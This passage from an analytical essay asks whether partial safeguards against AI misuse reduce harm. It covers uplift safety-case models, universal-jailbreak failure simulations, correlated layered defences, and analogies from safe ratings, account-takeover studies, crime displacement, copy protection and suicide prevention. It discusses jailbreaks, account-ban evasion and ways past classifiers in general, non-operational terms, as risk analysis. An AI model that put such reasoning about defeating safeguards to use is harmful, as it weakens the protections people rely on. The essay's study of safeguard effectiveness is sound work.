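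The example's assumptions favor the safeguard. Determined people are probably also more skilled, so a barrier that takes a casual misuser 30 hours to get past might take them three. The example also assumes that everyone has to find their own way past the barrier. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that cuts the guarded task from 40 hours to 12, 571 people finish, only 9% fewer than with no safeguard. Finally, it assumes that people who give up don't finish the job with another model, but whether they can depends on how good that model is.

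The example also leaves something out in the other direction, because it counts only hours and not the risk of getting caught. Some people who would willingly spend 40 hours on a harmful project wouldn't risk a visit from the police.

### The uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure that a developer could follow before releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer in the paper is hypothetical. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

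The developer begins by paying people to break its safeguards. Experts on the relevant harm write a set of requests that a wrongdoer would need answered. The testers, known as a red team, try to get the model to answer as many as they can, while the developer records how long they take. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for being as useful as the unguarded model's answer.

Account bans slow down real attackers, but constantly banning testers would waste time they could spend looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. So the developer lets the testers carry on, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team estimates how large the penalty should be by measuring how long it takes to regain access after a ban.

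The result is an evasion-cost curve, E(r), the total time a person has to spend on evasion to get r requests answered. It's a random variable, because some people find a way past much sooner than others. The model also needs these estimates, which come from experts and from tests of what the model can do:

- The time-cost curve, p(t), is the chance that an attempt succeeds if a person spends time t on it. There is one curve for a world without the assistant (p_none), one for the assistant without safeguards (p_pre) and one for the assistant with them (p_post).
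- The willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), describes how long people are prepared to spend. In the example above, it is the mixture of 950 casual and 50 determined people.
- The number of attempts in a year is a, and the damage done by each success is D.
- Q is the number of harmful requests that a person makes per unit of time when nothing gets in the way.

The effect of the safeguards enters through one rule:

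p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Without safeguards, someone who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. Safeguards add the time it takes to evade them, but a person who persists gets the same answers and so has the same chance of success. Suppose someone makes three requests a day and needs 90 of them answered, which takes 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 45 days, he has the same chance of success on day 75 as he would otherwise have had on day 30. In this example, the safeguards reduce harm only because some people give up between day 30 and day 75.

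To get the expected harm in a year, the model averages the chance of success over how long people persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none.

Both integrals run over all times from zero upwards. U is the uplift, the harm that the guarded assistant adds to what people would have done without it. The paper's printed formula for R_none contains p_pre instead of p_none. This must be a slip, because under the paper's own definitions, R_none uses the curve without an assistant. The printed version would also mean that no guarded assistant could add any harm, since safeguards can only delay people relative to p_pre.

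Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift similarly, as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. They want it to become a core measure of AI safety.

The reduction H₀ − H₁ is the harm that the safeguards prevent, where H₀ is the expected harm from the unguarded assistant and H₁ is R_post. Uplift, U, is the harm that the assistant adds despite the safeguards. A developer needs to know U when deciding whether to release a model, but the decision to drop a safeguard depends on H₀ − H₁ and the safeguard's drawbacks.

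The thousand would-be misusers illustrate both. Their case is a very simple version of the model, in which the chance of success jumps from zero to one after 10 hours and evasion always takes 30 hours. Suppose the task would take 100 hours without any AI. Then 54 people would finish it anyway, 48 of them determined. The unguarded AI adds 572 successes and the guarded one adds 124, so the safeguard prevents 448.

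The determined group's fall is only 1.5% partly because the model gives these people little help in the first place. About 47.6 of the 50 would succeed without AI, and the unguarded model raises that only to 49.8. But this result depends on the assumption, which Clymer and colleagues also make, that the model only saves time. If a model gave people an ability they couldn't otherwise get, however patient they were, the determined group would gain far more from it, and a weak safeguard would be much more worrying.

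The uplift model also leaves out many of the people critics have in mind, such as skilled criminals and intelligence services. It covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts only attempts that last more than two weeks. The model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent of one another, and that people make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards get in the way.

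Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false. They answer that a developer can err on the side of overstating the risk, for instance by hiring testers who are more skilled than a typical novice and letting them start with the easiest requests. But evaluations that are too cautious may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. They call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise presents the model as one way among others to connect safeguard tests to decisions.

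### What happens when the safeguards suddenly fail

The published jailbreak suggests that a safeguard could lose most of its value overnight. Clymer and colleagues simulated a worse case, in which a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day and makes the guarded assistant as useful as an unguarded one. In each run, people begin attempts at random times, and anyone partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears keeps their progress and goes faster from then on.

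In the simulation, risk climbs quickly after the failure and then levels off at a higher level. The rise still takes time because even with an unguarded assistant, these attempts take weeks or months. With Clymer and colleagues' example parameters, three months pass before the yearly rate of expected harm exceeds the developer's limit. They assume that the developer needs at most one month to respond by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. So even after a complete failure, the developer would have two months to spare.

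If the simulation is roughly right, a useful safeguard only has to hold, or fail visibly, for long enough that the developer can act before many people have finished. But Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the example parameters.

A month seems longer than a developer would need to switch a model off, since Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of the government's directive. Noticing the problem could take longer, because a wrongdoer with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after the release, pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when a novice could afford them. The simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try. That seems optimistic, and a developer would be wise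 to plan for a surge in attempts.

The bigger limitation is that a one-month response would come too late if a person could cause a disaster within days of getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem. Some cyberattacks may be like this, because one piece of working code can be all the attacker needs. The argument also fails for open-weight models, which the developer can't repair or withdraw.

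### When one success is enough

A critic can accept everything above and still object that, for harms where a single success would be a catastrophe, it's little comfort that 178 people succeed instead of 626.

Suppose people make n independent attempts in a year and each succeeds with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the effect of a safeguard that cuts p from 20% to 2%, first with 20 attempts a year and then with 1,000.

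| Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 4 | 99% | 3 months |
| 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 33% | 2½ years |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | almost 100% | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | almost 100% | 18 days |

With 20 attempts a year, the safeguard reduces the chance of at least one success from near certainty to about one in three. With 1,000 attempts, a success within the year is practically certain with or without it. The difference depends on the expected number of successes, n × p, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. If the safeguard brings that number well below one, the chance of a catastrophe falls almost in proportion, but if the number stays well above one, the chance barely changes.

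The objection is nearly right when many people are trying and the first success does all the damage, as when someone leaks a secret. But few disasters are like that. A second attack on a power grid does about as much damage as the first, so a safeguard that cut the number of attacks from 200 to 20 would prevent most of the damage, even though some attacks would still succeed.

Even in the more favourable case, the safeguard mostly delays a successful attack. If people keep making 20 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds within ten years. The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Clymer and colleagues point out that measures outside the model, such as using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, can make a successful attack less likely or less damaging. If people put such measures in place during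 the extra two years, the attack that eventually succeeds does less harm.

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical analysis of layered defences, notes that attackers can be dependent on one another. Suppose everyone relies on the same jailbreak, so all 20 attempts succeed or all 20 fail. If the average chance of success is still 2%, the chance of at least one success in a year is 2% instead of 33%, but a bad year brings 20 successes. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases. In practice, sharing a jailbreak would presumably also raise the average chance of success, and therefore the expected number.

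A deliberately started epidemic is the usual example of a harm where one success is too many. Experts who have estimated the risk think successes are very rare, so a barrier that stops only some people can still meaningfully reduce the chance of one. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk from individuals and very small groups by multiplying the number of people with various levels of scientific training by the share who could make a dangerous virus, the share who would get that far without being stopped, the share who would try, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

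He estimated the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to about 1% if AI systems became good enough at teaching laboratory skills and planning attacks and nobody took further precautions. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to about 14,000. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000, so the estimate is a much better reason to take the risk seriously than to trust any particular number. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimate for the higher figure was 8,000.

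In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity forecast the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3% to begin with, 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if protective measures were also in place. If the last two yearly risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the measures and 4% with them.

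That fall can't be attributed to safeguards on AI models alone, because the experts were judging a package that included jailbreak protections, a requirement to keep the weights of the most advanced models private, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The estimates are also opinions about events that have never happened. Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

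Some later evidence points the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a mid-2025 randomised trial of how much access to language models helps people with laboratory work. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak would only double. One likely reason is that much of the risk comes from people who don't need a model's help, or from steps that laboratory skill doesn't affect. Safeguards on models can't remove that part of the risk.

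### Layers that fail together

How much defence in depth helps depends on whether the same attempts defeat every layer. Suppose an attempt has to get past three layers, each of which would stop 70% of attempts on its own. If the layers fail independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of attempts get through. If the same attempts defeat all three, 30% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

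Safety engineers often picture layered safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that safety-critical industries reach very high levels of safety by multiplying small chances of failure, but this works only if the failures are independent.

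Real layers are usually somewhere between the extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that judge the same request. If the layers let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attempts, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. For two layers that each let through 30%, the result is 9% when ρ is zero, 19.5% when it is 0.5 and 30% when it is one. So correlation makes a second layer less valuable, but the layer still helps as long as it blocks anything that the first one misses.

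If the layers are otherwise good, even a small weakness they share can matter more than all their other flaws. Three independent layers that each miss one attempt in a hundred would together miss one in a million. If one attempt in a thousand exploits a flaw that all three share, the combined failure rate is about one in a thousand, and improving the layers separately won't help much. Engineers worry about shared flaws even in systems that nobody is attacking. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, lists common causes of failure among the reasons safety there can't be reduced to independent checks.

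Computer security has the same problem. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) examined running different versions of a program across a network so that one flaw doesn't expose every machine. Programmers tend to make the same mistakes, so the versions often share flaws. Treating the flaws as independent therefore overstated the effort an attacker would need. The overlap made no difference against an attacker who could already exploit every flaw. According to *Defense in Depth*, overlap also makes it harder to compensate for weak defences by adding more of them.

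Attackers make the layers more likely to fail together than they would by chance, because they can try many versions of a request and keep the one that works. Whether any request gets past every layer then matters more than the average share that each layer lets through. Many AI safeguards also examine the same text and protect the same model, so attackers can exploit what they have in common. Once somebody finds a jailbreak that defeats every layer, people will share it.

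Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on a small open-weight model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests and an automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced. The attacker succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model. Five safeguards made no clear difference, a sixth reduced its success rate to 65%, and the seventh, a classifier, reduced it to 3%. A different kind of attacker got past the same classifier 19% of the time. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got past the combined safeguards than expected from their separate results. The combination also refused 83% of the harmless requests in a test set, rather than the expected 60%.

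Most of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place. They didn't find that particular pairs of safeguards shared weaknesses. The work is a preprint on old, weak models, so it provides little evidence about how well the layers around current commercial models perform. But it is a good reason to distrust any claim about layered safeguards that was calculated by multiplying their individual failure rates.

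Layers are less likely to fail together if they respond to different things. For example, a classifier judges a text, while a ban responds to an account's history. In the three-layer example, suppose each try has the same chance of success and each failed try carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban. About 36% of persistent attackers then get through before they are banned if the layers fail independently, compared with about 90% if the layers fail together. Without bans, everyone who kept trying would eventually get through in both cases, so the filters and bans work better together than either does alone.

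The checks can also be outside the AI company. A person who gets past every safeguard on a model and has instructions for making a virus may still need to order genetic material. If the supplier screens orders, that check doesn't depend on the model's safeguards having worked.

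## What has security engineering learned from barriers that can be broken?

People who design safes, locks and login systems have long accepted the critic's first premise, that a determined person can get past any barrier. So they measure how much time, equipment and skill an attacker needs to get past each one. They and criminologists have also studied what real attackers do when they meet a barrier.

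### Safes rated in minutes

Blaze (2004) explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that the safe trade assumes every safe can eventually be opened. The trade compares safes by the time and resources needed to open them and by how much evidence that leaves.

In the United States, the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) rates safes this way. The *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), from UL's standards arm, ULSE, sets out classes such as TL-15, TRTL-30 and TXTL-60X6. TL stands for tools, TR adds cutting torches, and TX adds explosives. The number is the minutes the safe must resist attack, and X6 means that testers attack the body of the safe as well as the door. According to Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take longer.

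UL tests home gun safes too. Until 2016 it used a single test, a five-minute attack with common hand tools. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) describes the three levels that replaced it. At the first level, one technician still spends five minutes with drills, screwdrivers and hammers. At the second, two technicians have ten minutes and more aggressive tools, and the safe fails if they can make a six-square-inch hole in the front. At the third, the tools are even more aggressive, and the safe fails if the hole reaches two square inches.

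The value of a delay depends on who might turn up during it. Even fifteen minutes or an hour can help protect a fortune in jewellery, because a burglar has to spend that time making noise in a building where a guard or a neighbour might hear him. Blaze notes that some US government containers are rated at zero minutes against forced entry, yet opening one outside a laboratory may take an hour or more and attract considerable attention.

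Blaze also warns against treating the ratings as guaranteed minimums. Testers work in good conditions with the best equipment, so most burglars will need longer. But a tool or technique unknown at the time of the test could make the job much quicker. An attacker may also bypass the steel by opening the lock. Most commercial safes have combination locks that are considered secure only against non-experts, and someone with the right training can open them without leaving a trace.

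Electronic locks can fail in the same way. Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, reported that two researchers had found two ways to open a popular brand of electronic safe lock. The more dangerous one exploited a feature meant for locksmiths and needed no special equipment, so the time it would take to drill through the door no longer mattered. One of the researchers said that it seemed to work on "almost any Securam Prologic lock in the world".

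AI developers report some of their tests in similar terms. Anthropic's statement that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in thousands of hours is similar to the rating on a safe. The figure shows how long those testers failed with the methods they had, and someone with a better method might need less time.

### The work factor

Computer scientists borrowed this way of thinking from physical security in the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's classic tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), adopted the idea of a "work factor", the effort needed to get around a protection. A designer should compare that effort with the resources of a likely attacker.

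Their example is a password of four letters, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one every five seconds without a break would need about 26 days to try them all, so the password might be good enough against that person. A computer trying a million a second would finish in less than half a second, which makes the password nearly worthless against it. Whether the password is strong enough therefore depends on who is attacking it.

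But Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principle applied only imperfectly to computers. Designers can calculate a work factor when the attacker has to search a known number of possibilities. Many protections can't be defeated by such a search, so an attacker has to find an indirect route, such as a mistake in the program or an accidental hardware failure, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole.

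This warning applies to AI models even more than to the computers of 1975. An attacker trying to get past a trained refusal doesn't have a fixed number of combinations to try, and looking for a jailbreak is much more like looking for a programmer's mistake than guessing a password. A developer can measure how long its testers take to find a jailbreak, but it can't calculate how long the next person will take.

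Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and every organised attempt they knew of to break into a general-purpose system had succeeded. They still recommended eight design principles for protection, which reduce risk because they tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

They also described compromise recording, a second idea from physical security. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet won't keep a thief out, but he has to damage the cabinet to get in, so the owner finds out and can act. For example, an army that knows the enemy has its battle plan can write another. Computer systems rarely used the idea then, because a clever attacker could erase the evidence. Developers of closed AI models are in a better position, because the record of what a user asked stays on their own servers, and a jailbreak doesn't give the user control over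 it.

### Bots, phishers and targeted attackers

Online accounts provide some of the best evidence on how imperfect barriers perform, because large companies see huge numbers of attacks and can check afterwards which ones succeeded. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google and New York University, examined what happened when someone with a stolen or guessed password tried to log in to another person's Google account. If a login looks suspicious, for instance because it comes from a new country, Google asks for a second proof of identity.

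The team assembled three sets of attacks from logins in early 2018. The first was 300,000 attempts by automated programs, or bots. The second was 50,867 challenges that Google had put to phishers, who trick large numbers of people into handing over their passwords. The third was 453 challenges put to attackers who had targeted particular people, across 214 accounts. The table shows the share of challenges that the attackers failed.

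| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Give the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approve a prompt on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

The first two figures for targeted attackers come from very few attempts and have margins of error of 20 points or more. The other two are more precise. Text messages let through 4% of phishers but 24% of targeted attackers, who have more time for each victim and probably better tools. Asking for a phone number stopped every bot in the sample but only about a quarter of phishers, so testing it only on bots would have made it seem far more effective than it was against phishers.

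Even these figures may overstate how well the challenges stop a persistent attacker. Successful targeted attacks involved as many as nine challenges, so some attackers kept trying until they got in. If an attacker had a 24% chance of success each time and the attempts were independent, he would have a better than even chance of getting in within three attempts. The figures for bots may also overstate the protection, because some bots only check whether a password works and never try to answer the challenge.

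Doerfler and colleagues recommend security keys, small physical devices that prove who is logging in, for people at particular risk. The keys stopped every attack in the data, but only two of those attacks were targeted.

The challenges also made it harder for honest users to sign in. In one experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it. Across the study, 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in at the first challenge, although over 97% got into their accounts within a short time. Google (2019) cited this friction and the risk of locking people out as its reasons for not challenging every login. It challenges only logins that look suspicious, so most honest users rarely see a challenge.

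Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied the business accounts that Microsoft manages for other organisations. Multifactor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity. Microsoft couldn't investigate every suspected break-in, so specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. The team then estimated the total with a method that epidemiologists use to count people who don't report their drug use.

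They estimated that attackers broke into 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%. Among 7,861 protected accounts whose passwords had leaked and which attackers had then tried to enter, the second factor stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Text messages failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's authentication app.

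All six members of the team worked for Microsoft, which sells these products. The comparison also wasn't randomised, and organisations that turn on multifactor authentication are probably more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate its effect. The figures for leaked passwords are less open to this criticism, because attackers already had the right password for all of those accounts. But Meyer and colleagues didn't report targeted attacks separately, and the average could be high even if the rate was much lower for the few people a skilled attacker most wants to reach.

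By the same estimates, attackers broke into about 59,000 accounts that had multifactor authentication and seven million that didn't. Even thousands of examples of break-ins to protected accounts wouldn't show that multifactor authentication doesn't work, because they leave out the break-ins to accounts without it.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

These studies count attempted attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why there aren't many more. Most internet users neglect even basic precautions, yet most of them appear to come to no harm in any given year. That is hard to reconcile with the common view that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, since nearly everybody has a weak link.

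They answer that an attacker who targets huge numbers of people has to make a profit across all his attempts, including those that fail. Someone who knows your dog's name might be able to guess your password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

A little algebra makes the point clearer. Suppose that attacking one account costs c, that the attack works on a share q of accounts, and that each success brings in g on average. The attack is profitable only if

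q × g > c.

If a pet's name opens one account in a thousand and each of those accounts yields $200, the attack brings in an average of 20 cents per account. Five minutes spent looking for the name would cost more than that. There are a thousand accounts in every million that would be worth robbing, but the attacker can't tell which they are without doing the work on all of them. (These numbers are invented.)

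A modest barrier can therefore end a whole kind of attack. Suppose an attack costs 15 cents per account and brings in 20. A safeguard that stops only a third of the successes reduces the income to about 13 cents, which is less than the attack costs, so a rational criminal will give up. The safeguard then prevents all the harm from that attack, although most attempts would still have worked. People who don't have the safeguard benefit too, as long as the attacker can't tell who they are. Attacks that cost very little are harder to stop this way, which is one reason spam persists. If the attack in this example cost only one cent per account, the safeguard would have to stop more than 95% of successes to make it unprofitable.

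In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley examined targeted attackers, who have to put work into each victim and so reach far fewer people than attackers who automate everything. To make up for this, they need victims who are worth much more than average and whose value is visible from outside. The internet had close to two billion users at the time, so even if two million people had been making a living from targeted attacks, there would have been about a thousand users for each attacker.

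The argument works only if attackers want money and will stop when they're losing it. An intelligence service that wants to read a particular dissident's email doesn't need to cover its costs, and someone who wants to kill strangers for a cause isn't trying to make money. A barrier can still stop these attackers, because they run out of time, skill or patience, but making an attack unprofitable won't. The economics of attacks is therefore a much better reason to expect safeguards to reduce fraud than to expect them to reduce espionage or terrorism.

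Even fraud gives the critic some support, because a criminal faces a login challenge for every account he attacks but may have to get past an AI model's safeguards only once. If a fraudster spends 30 hours doing that and then uses the model to write to 100,000 people, he has spent about one second per victim on evasion. Fraud that used to require individual attention may also become easy enough to try on everyone. Account bans make this harder, because he has to find a way back in every time the developer shuts him out.

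### Does blocked crime move elsewhere?

Neither of the account studies followed the attackers afterwards. A phisher who couldn't get into one account may have moved on to someone else's, in which case the barrier protected the first account's owner without reducing crime. Criminologists have studied this possibility for decades, mostly for crimes such as burglary and car theft.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of practical measures that make a crime harder or riskier to commit. They could check for displacement in 102 of the evaluations, which gave them 574 observations because many evaluations examined several places or kinds of crime. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, they found the opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Crime also fell in places or among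 targets that the measure didn't cover, possibly because offenders don't know exactly where the new precautions stop.

In the 13 studies where the two effects could be compared, any increase in crime elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved. Later work on larger areas also found no significant displacement overall.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss displacement by looking in the wrong place, since a burglar who takes up credit card fraud in another city won't appear in the figures for the next street.

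Car immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key, allow a better test because researchers know which cars have them. The European Union required them in all new cars from October 1998. In *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016), the economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard used Dutch records to compare thefts of cars built before and after the rule. Some thieves switched to older cars without the device. Even counting those thefts, van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the rule cut the risk of car theft by about half on average.

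This is strong evidence against the general claim that blocked crime simply moves elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about whether a wrongdoer refused by one AI model will switch to another. A car thief who prefers new cars can't sell an old one for the same price, and a burglar may not know the next neighbourhood, whereas switching models can take a few minutes. Unprotected cars also became rarer every year as owners scrapped them, while open-weight models keep getting better. Displacement depends on how good the alternative is and how easy it is to switch to, so researchers have to measure displacement for each kind of misuse.

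### Two barriers that mostly failed

The critic can point to security measures that burdened honest people while doing little to stop anyone else. Copy protection on music and films is probably the best known. In 1999 programmers broke the encryption on DVDs and published a program that removed it. After that, nobody else needed to understand the encryption, and most people didn't even need the program because they could download a film that somebody else had already unlocked.

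In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England, Peinado and Willman, explained why this was likely to keep happening. Some users will always manage to make an unprotected copy of anything widely distributed. Once they can share it easily, the protection no longer keeps it from everyone else. A copy-protected disc could therefore be worse than a pirated file, because only paying customers had to put up with the restrictions. Apple removed copy protection from the music in its online store in 2009.

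The average effort needed to break the encryption is irrelevant here, because even if 99.9% of customers can't break it, they only need one person who can.

Still, a delay can be worth paying for even with copy protection. In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (2024), William Volckmann estimated that games lost about a fifth of their revenue, on average, when someone broke the protection in the first week after release. When it held for about three months, the loss was close to zero. Games make most of their money early, so protection can preserve most of that revenue even if someone is certain to break it later.

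Safe makers can partly prevent a method that breaks one safe from working on all the others. According to Blaze, many safes contain devices that jam the bolts when they detect an attack. On mass-produced safes, an expert can predict where these devices are and avoid setting them off, so they mainly stop novices. Some expensive safes have them in random positions that differ in every unit, so experience with one safe is less useful on the next.

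American limits on exporting cryptography failed for a different reason. For most of the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and American companies could generally sell software abroad only if its encryption keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that a well-equipped attacker could try them all. In 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days, mostly with idle computers.

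Foreigners could get stronger encryption without violating American law or cracking American software, because the mathematics was in published journals and programmers in other countries could use it as well as anyone. In 1999, researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in early 2000.

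The limits may have achieved more than this suggests. Many people abroad used the weak version of American software because it was what they had, which presumably helped American intelligence. But anyone with a serious reason to hide something could get strong encryption, and those were the people the government most wanted to watch. The policy also did harm long after it ended, which makes it a real example of Hirschman's perversity thesis. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old, weak encryption and that attackers could exploit it against ordinary users, including Americans.

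### Which AI safeguards have the same weaknesses?

Refusals trained into an open-weight model have the same weakness as copy protection. Once one person removes them and publishes the altered model, everyone else can download it. A wrongdoer can also work on the model in private for as long as he likes, without risking detection through repeated failures.

A published jailbreak for a closed model is similar at first, because people who couldn't have found it themselves can use it. But film studios couldn't change the encryption on discs they had already sold, whereas Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of the order to suspend Fable 5. Everyone who uses the jailbreak also has to send it to the developer's servers, where someone may notice. This makes the safeguard more like a game's copy protection, whose value depends on how long it holds and how quickly the developer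 repairs it.

Account bans and identity checks are more like login challenges. Each person has to get past them separately, so one wrongdoer's success doesn't automatically let in the rest. Wrongdoers can still buy verified accounts, but they have to pay for each one and may lose it the next day.

Restricted access most resembles the limits on cryptography. It can work only until an equally good model is available elsewhere. Refusing to give out information that anyone can find in a library fails for the same reason. How well these safeguards work depends mostly on how far behind the alternatives are.

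## What do partial measures achieve in public health?

Security researchers often can't tell what an attacker did after giving up. Public-health researchers have an easier job, because many governments record nearly every death and its cause. If a measure only moves deaths from one cause to another, the records should show it.

Public health researchers judge a measure by what happens to a rate, meaning the number of cases in a population over a given time, usually per 100,000 people a year. They don't expect it to prevent every case. They ask how far the rate fell, whether something else explains the fall, whether another rate rose in response, and what people gave up in exchange.

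### The prevention paradox

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose published the paper *Sick individuals and sick populations*. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains that Rose separated the question of why a particular person falls ill from the question of why one population has more illness than another. Doctors who start from the individual tend to look for and protect the people in most danger, which Rose called a high-risk strategy. A population strategy tries to lower everybody's risk, even if only by a little.

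Suppose that in a hypothetical town of 1,000, 50 people each have a 20% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years and the other 950 each have a 3% chance. The high-risk group would have about 10 heart attacks and everyone else about 28. A treatment that fully protected the high-risk group would prevent about 10. A change in diet that cut everyone's risk by a third would leave everyone with some risk but prevent about 13.

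Rose called one consequence of this the prevention paradox. A measure can do a lot for a population even though it "offers little to each participating individual", as *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes him. In the example, 100 of the lower-risk people have to change their diet for ten years to prevent one heart attack among them, and nobody will know which person avoided it. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* uses the term for the underlying pattern, that most cases come from the large group at low or moderate risk. It gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for more of the total disease than heavy drinkers do.

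According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose also warned that a population measure exposes everyone to its side effects while giving each person only a small chance of benefit, so people have little motivation to accept it. An honest programmer is in much the same position when a classifier interrupts his work. He was never going to attack anyone, so he notices the interruption but sees no benefit. His irritation is a real drawback, but he can't tell from his own experience whether the classifier works.

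Rose was counting cases that are about equally bad, but a determined misuser of AI may do far more damage than a casual one. Where a few attackers do most of the damage, it makes more sense to use a high-risk strategy, which focuses on the most dangerous users, for example by watching for accounts that behave like theirs.

### "They will find another way"

In the 1950s, an official opposed a suicide barrier on the Golden Gate Bridge, arguing that people would kill themselves anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Golden Gate Bridge's new suicide barrier works* (2026). People have made the same objection to almost every attempt to prevent suicide by restricting access to the means. The objection combines evasion and substitution, and researchers have tested it for half a century.

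These measures exist to protect people in a suicidal crisis, who aren't wrongdoers. The comparison with misuse is only about what happens when a strongly motivated person meets an obstacle.

The best-known test happened by accident, when British suppliers gradually replaced the poisonous gas used in homes with a much safer one, starting in the late 1950s, for commercial reasons. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963, or nearly 2,300, and for almost none by 1975. Total suicides fell by about 2,000 over the same period, so some people may have switched to other methods, but not many.

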